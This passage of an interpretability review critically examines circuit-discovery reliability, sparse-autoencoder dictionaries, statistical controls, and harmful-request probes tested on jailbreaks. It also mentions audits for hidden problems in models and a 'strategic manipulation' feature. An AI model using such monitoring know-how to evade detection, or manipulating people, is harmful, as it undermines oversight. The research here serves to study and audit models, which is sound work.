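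Band-specific edges were also unstable. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to every condition. But the common edges alone recovered just 14% of the circuit's accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. Adding the edges shared by most bands raised recovery to at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping only the edges found in every run could therefore discard much of a working circuit, so it is safer to keep those found in most runs.

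Swapping internal representations between bands didn't reveal separate mechanisms either. To check that their tests could find real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave the same general result as the copying task.

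These findings are compatible with those of *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ from one another and zeroed everything outside them, which shows how different working circuits can be. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC without forcing the circuits to differ, and replaced removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts. Their results show that the differences that arise in ordinary use of ACDC may be harmless. The results support a shared mechanism only for copying repeated text, a very simple skill that is probably among the most uniform things these models do.

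Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected connections. The faithfulness test in "Sparse Feature Circuits" also kept all connections among the selected nodes. The apparent accuracy of feature circuits might therefore be inflated too, but Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test them.

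### Transfer between variants of a task

Changing the sentence template, unlike changing word frequency, may alter the structure of the task. Indirect object identification has two standard templates, which differ in whether the right answer is the first or second of the opening names. When Chen and colleagues banned their three edges on the mixed task, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy. It did find sparse, accurate circuits without those edges when they ran it on each template separately.

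They interpret this as further evidence that no component is essential. A simpler explanation is that, within one template, a circuit can always output the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name occurs twice. Separating the templates may therefore have replaced the original task with two easier ones. Running each circuit on the other template would show which explanation is right, since a circuit that relies on position should get nearly everything wrong there.

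Other work suggests that circuits do differ between templates. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that single-prompt circuits for this task fall into families by template in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, but didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* reports circuits that fail to transfer between variants of one task. Averaging over a mixed dataset can hide such a failure, because the combined circuit may contain a separate part for each variant.

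Even the copying circuits didn't transfer equally well in both directions. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words got 92.1% right on common words, while circuits from common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges, which probably explains the difference. In the agreement task, where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Transfer tests therefore need to compare circuits of similar size. Otherwise, a larger circuit may seem more general only because it keeps more of the model.

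## How researchers interpret the gap

Published circuits tend to look clearer and more stable than the ones people find when they repeat the work, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the dictionaries, some think readers expect too much from a graph, and others attribute the gap to ordinary statistical error. A fourth group would rather ask whether a method is useful than whether its circuits are right. Several people hold more than one of these views.

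### Immature dictionaries

Udell and colleagues mainly blamed the dictionaries for their failure on GPT-2 small, and expected dictionaries spanning several layers to do better. The best argument for this view is that dictionaries have specific faults, and researchers have made progress on some of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mention Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which seem to have reduced absorption substantially with a fairly small change to the training objective. They also say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one, which is a good reason not to give up on dictionaries yet.

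It is hard to tell when a dictionary has improved. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading designs on synthetic data in which the true features are known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. This leaves plenty of room for better dictionaries, but it also means that better reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has improved.

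Readability scores can mislead too. To illustrate an extreme case that Smith and colleagues describe, suppose an activation has 2,000 dimensions and its dictionary has 100,000 features. 98,000 features each respond to one particular pair of tokens, and the other 2,000 are unreadable but reconstruct the whole activation. The average feature would look very interpretable, yet the unreadable ones would carry nearly all the information in a circuit. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

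Some of these problems also occur in circuits that don't use a dictionary, so better dictionaries can't fix them. Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are built from the model's own parts, and they still change with the choice of ablation, attribution method and search method.

### Graphs as hypotheses

A more modest view is that a graph is a list of guesses, which researchers should accept only after testing them by intervening on the original model. Anthropic's attribution-graph papers largely follow this practice. In a discussion under the DeepMind post, one of the team's researchers compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but don't always divide it the way one would like. The researcher liked the papers on cross-layer transcoders because they allow manual corrections and don't rely on having found the model's "true basis".

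Samuel Marks, who co-wrote "Sparse Feature Circuits", largely agreed. He had long thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, then vague, approximate interpretability should already be useful. On this view, it matters much less that two searches return different graphs, because a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to test.

Smith and colleagues looked for features that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and one of the best responded to question marks. When they checked, only the harmless examples contained questions. Anyone could confirm this by reading the data, so the finding held whether or not the feature was a real unit of the model's computation.

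One reply is that simpler methods can produce the same guesses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines revealed spurious correlations and poor-quality data about as well as sparse autoencoders did. In one such baseline, as Smith and colleagues describe it, researchers train a linear classifier on the activations and read the texts it scores highest.

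A more serious reply is that intervention tests can reject a correct hypothesis or support a wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, reviews cases in which removing a component changed nothing because another pathway compensated. In other cases, patching part of an activation changed the output by switching on a different pathway. Controls such as Birardi and Paulo's random features help, but many studies don't include them.

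### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample and should come with a measure of its uncertainty. A researcher wants to know the average effect of an edge $e$ over all prompts of some kind, but has only $n$ pairs of clean and corrupted prompts:

$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_i')$$

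Here $S$ is the effect of patching the edge on one pair. The search then keeps the edges with the largest averages, so small errors in those averages can change the resulting circuit. Suppose two edges have true effects of 0.11 and 0.09, there is room for only one, and each average has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the search picks the wrong edge about a quarter of the time.

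Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with edge attribution patching. Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. The variation matters mainly if it changes which circuit is selected.

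The researchers used bootstrapping, sampling examples from the original dataset with replacement to make 100 new datasets. They ran the whole EAP-IG search on each and compared the resulting circuits. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, where 1 means the two circuits have identical edges.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
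|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
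| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The researchers suggest 0.8 under bootstrapping as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight cases reaches it.

However, some of these circuits were poor. In the bootstrap runs, the Llama circuits for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66–69% of prompts, and those for verb agreement on 75–80%. A faithfulness test would have rejected them, so their instability is weak evidence about good circuits. The greater-than circuits are better evidence because they disagreed with the model on only 21% of prompts and still shared fewer than half their edges.

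It's also odd that bootstrapping gave less stable circuits than new datasets did, since a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But in the base Llama model, the error of the indirect-object circuits also fell from 66% to 15% with new datasets, so I suspect that the datasets differed in size or in some other way.

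The choice of method sometimes mattered even more. The researchers ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama, using the same data. On the greater-than task, one version found a circuit of 10 edges and another found a circuit of 28, and the reported overlap implies they shared only three. Each circuit's answers differed from the model's on about a fifth of prompts, so that score doesn't favor either circuit.

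The results for GPT-2 small look less chaotic. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the greater-than task, they got 330 circuits, but only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Fewer than ten edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The searches evidently select different edges from roughly the same small part of the model.

The strongest objection to a stability threshold is that different edges may perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this for copying repeated text, where a rule based only on overlap would have rejected interchangeable circuits. Their test could reliably detect accuracy differences of about 1.3–2.6 percentage points or more, depending on the model, so any specialisation it missed was probably small. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally and might hide a stable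 core. They also distinguish instability, which more data might fix, from non-identifiability, which it can't. Both studies used attention heads and MLP blocks, so their numbers may not apply to feature circuits.

### The dead salmon

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested a very large number of places in the brain. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 places where nothing is happening gives about 50 positive results.

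According to *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on how neuroscientists present their images, the study's message was only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. Yet people often cite the study as proof that brain imaging is unreliable. Many readers remember the image from before the correction and overlook the result after it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similar demonstration, in which researchers ran BERT, an older language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several parts of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. The classifier's result is harder to explain away, so, as with feature labels, a classifier using a trained model's activations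 has to do better than one using a random model's.

This check can take little compute. Researchers can randomise a single block of the model, rotate the activations at one layer or shuffle the labels, then repeat the analysis. If the real result beats all $B$ random versions, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

A fully random model has no behaviour for a circuit to recover, so circuits need a harder control, such as Drori's nonsense task.

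*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a problem that neither larger samples nor corrections can solve. It treats an explanation $e$ as something that answers questions $q$ about the model, including questions about interventions. The explanation's error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{the model's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer from } e)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations have the same lowest error, the questions can't identify the right one. Suppose a model gets the answer right whenever head A or head B is working. A circuit with only head A reproduces every answer, and so does a circuit with only head B, however many prompts we try. We need a different kind of question, such as what happens when someone removes head A. The circuit with only head A predicts failure, but the model still succeeds, so we know something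 is missing.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as some researchers would, doesn't help here because both circuits have one head. A realist might answer that the network still implements one particular algorithm, whatever our tests can show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this may be true, but points out that a realist also needs evidence that singles out the algorithm. The paper exempts exploratory work from its demands, so researchers could still treat graphs as hypotheses. They would need error bars and controls once they presented a hypothesis as a finding.

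### Usefulness on real tasks

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a task people already care about, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

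The researchers expected classifiers based on a few features to do better on unfamiliar examples, because a few meaningful concepts should generalise better than a mixture of everything in the activations. Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did better, scoring about 0.999 on these examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

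The dictionaries had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar examples than one trained on the original activations. After the extra training, the difference was 0.039. The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionaries because the researchers had used features to find and remove spurious patterns from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

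The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool. It was also pessimistic about transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on. The probing result was only one reason for this. Other groups had reported disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and the few successes seemed rather niche.

Marks thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because that depends on whether relying on a few concepts helps classification. He thought a fairer test would let a person use the feature labels to decide which features a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task, and that such a large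 gap suggests the dictionaries failed to find the right concepts.

I find Marks's objection convincing, though limited. The experiment doesn't test circuits either, since it involves no attribution or edges. But it still gives some reason to doubt that the features in a dictionary are the concepts the model uses, because a simple probe found a good direction for harmful intent and the dictionaries didn't.

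Simple baselines had recently matched several results that had seemed to favour sparse autoencoders, including the word-deletion result for SHIFT. Marks took this as a reason to think that interpretability as a whole, not just sparse autoencoders, is needed less often than he had believed. He still thought it could help when nobody has data that separates the unwanted reasoning from the wanted kind. For example, the training data may not show whether a model tells people what it believes or what it expects them to believe, because the two nearly always coincide. He guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. Another commenter doubted that such data would often be missing in practice, because researchers could put their effort into creating it instead of into interpretability.

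DeepMind's team later moved further in the practical direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress on a concrete task. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. On this approach, a feature circuit is worth using only if it does something that a simpler method can't.

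Critics worry that this discourages basic research. One commenter on the post argued that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that interpretability takes a lot of initial work but has to compete with methods that don't, so only work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Tests on practical tasks also need controls and error bars, because a method can do well on them by luck.

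### Features and graphs in safety reports

AI companies have started to use these methods in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In the early 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This modest wording fits the view of graphs as hypotheses and doesn't imply that a graph is complete or shows the only mechanism.

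For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods, the researchers used gradient attribution to find causally important features. A list of features from one layer has no edges to test, but the attribution scores are still estimates that need support from interventions and random controls.

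Feature labels need separate evidence. The summary lists features called "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such a label usually describes the texts on which the feature is active. The guilt label doesn't show that the model feels guilt, and a feature may play a different role in the case under investigation. Anthropic has mislabelled addition features, so other labels may be wrong too. Outside researchers can't check labels in a closed model without access to its activations, so they depend on the company to report its controls.

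Audits also need a comparison with simpler methods. In an auditing game, teams look for a hidden problem in a model. Marks mentions one in which searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. But an outside auditor may not have access to the training data.

### What gets published

Many of the critical results on feature circuits first appeared as forum posts. Udell, Hua and Drori all published this way, and Smith and colleagues chose the format because they didn't think their results were a good fit for a paper. Researchers can share negative results quickly in forum posts, and the comments often improve them. Some critical work, such as that of Kantamneni and colleagues, appears in conference papers, but a reader who looks only there will get a more favourable picture of feature circuits.

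Good baselines can also go unnoticed in papers about other methods. A commenter on the DeepMind post described a 2023 project which found that subtracting one class's average activation from another's gives a direction that works well for both classification and steering. The result appeared only as one figure in a long paper on another method, and the commenter thought in hindsight that it should have been more prominent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reports that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly misled the team at first. The advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline, so someone who had stopped earlier would have published a positive result in good faith.

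Access to code and dictionaries has improved. Bayat Makou and colleagues released their code and data, and public dictionaries now exist for several open models. Other researchers can use these to reproduce reported numbers and test new prompts, but not to learn how the original researchers chose their examples. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about their selection and estimate how often the method gave them satisfying insight. Readers could judge other case studies much better if those studies included such an estimate.

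*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers preregister their analyses, use standard measures of effect size and share the activations they record. Sharing is the easiest of these to put off, but unshared data can be lost. *Go Figure* reports that the original scans from the salmon study are now lost, so anyone who wants to check the result would have to scan another dead salmon.
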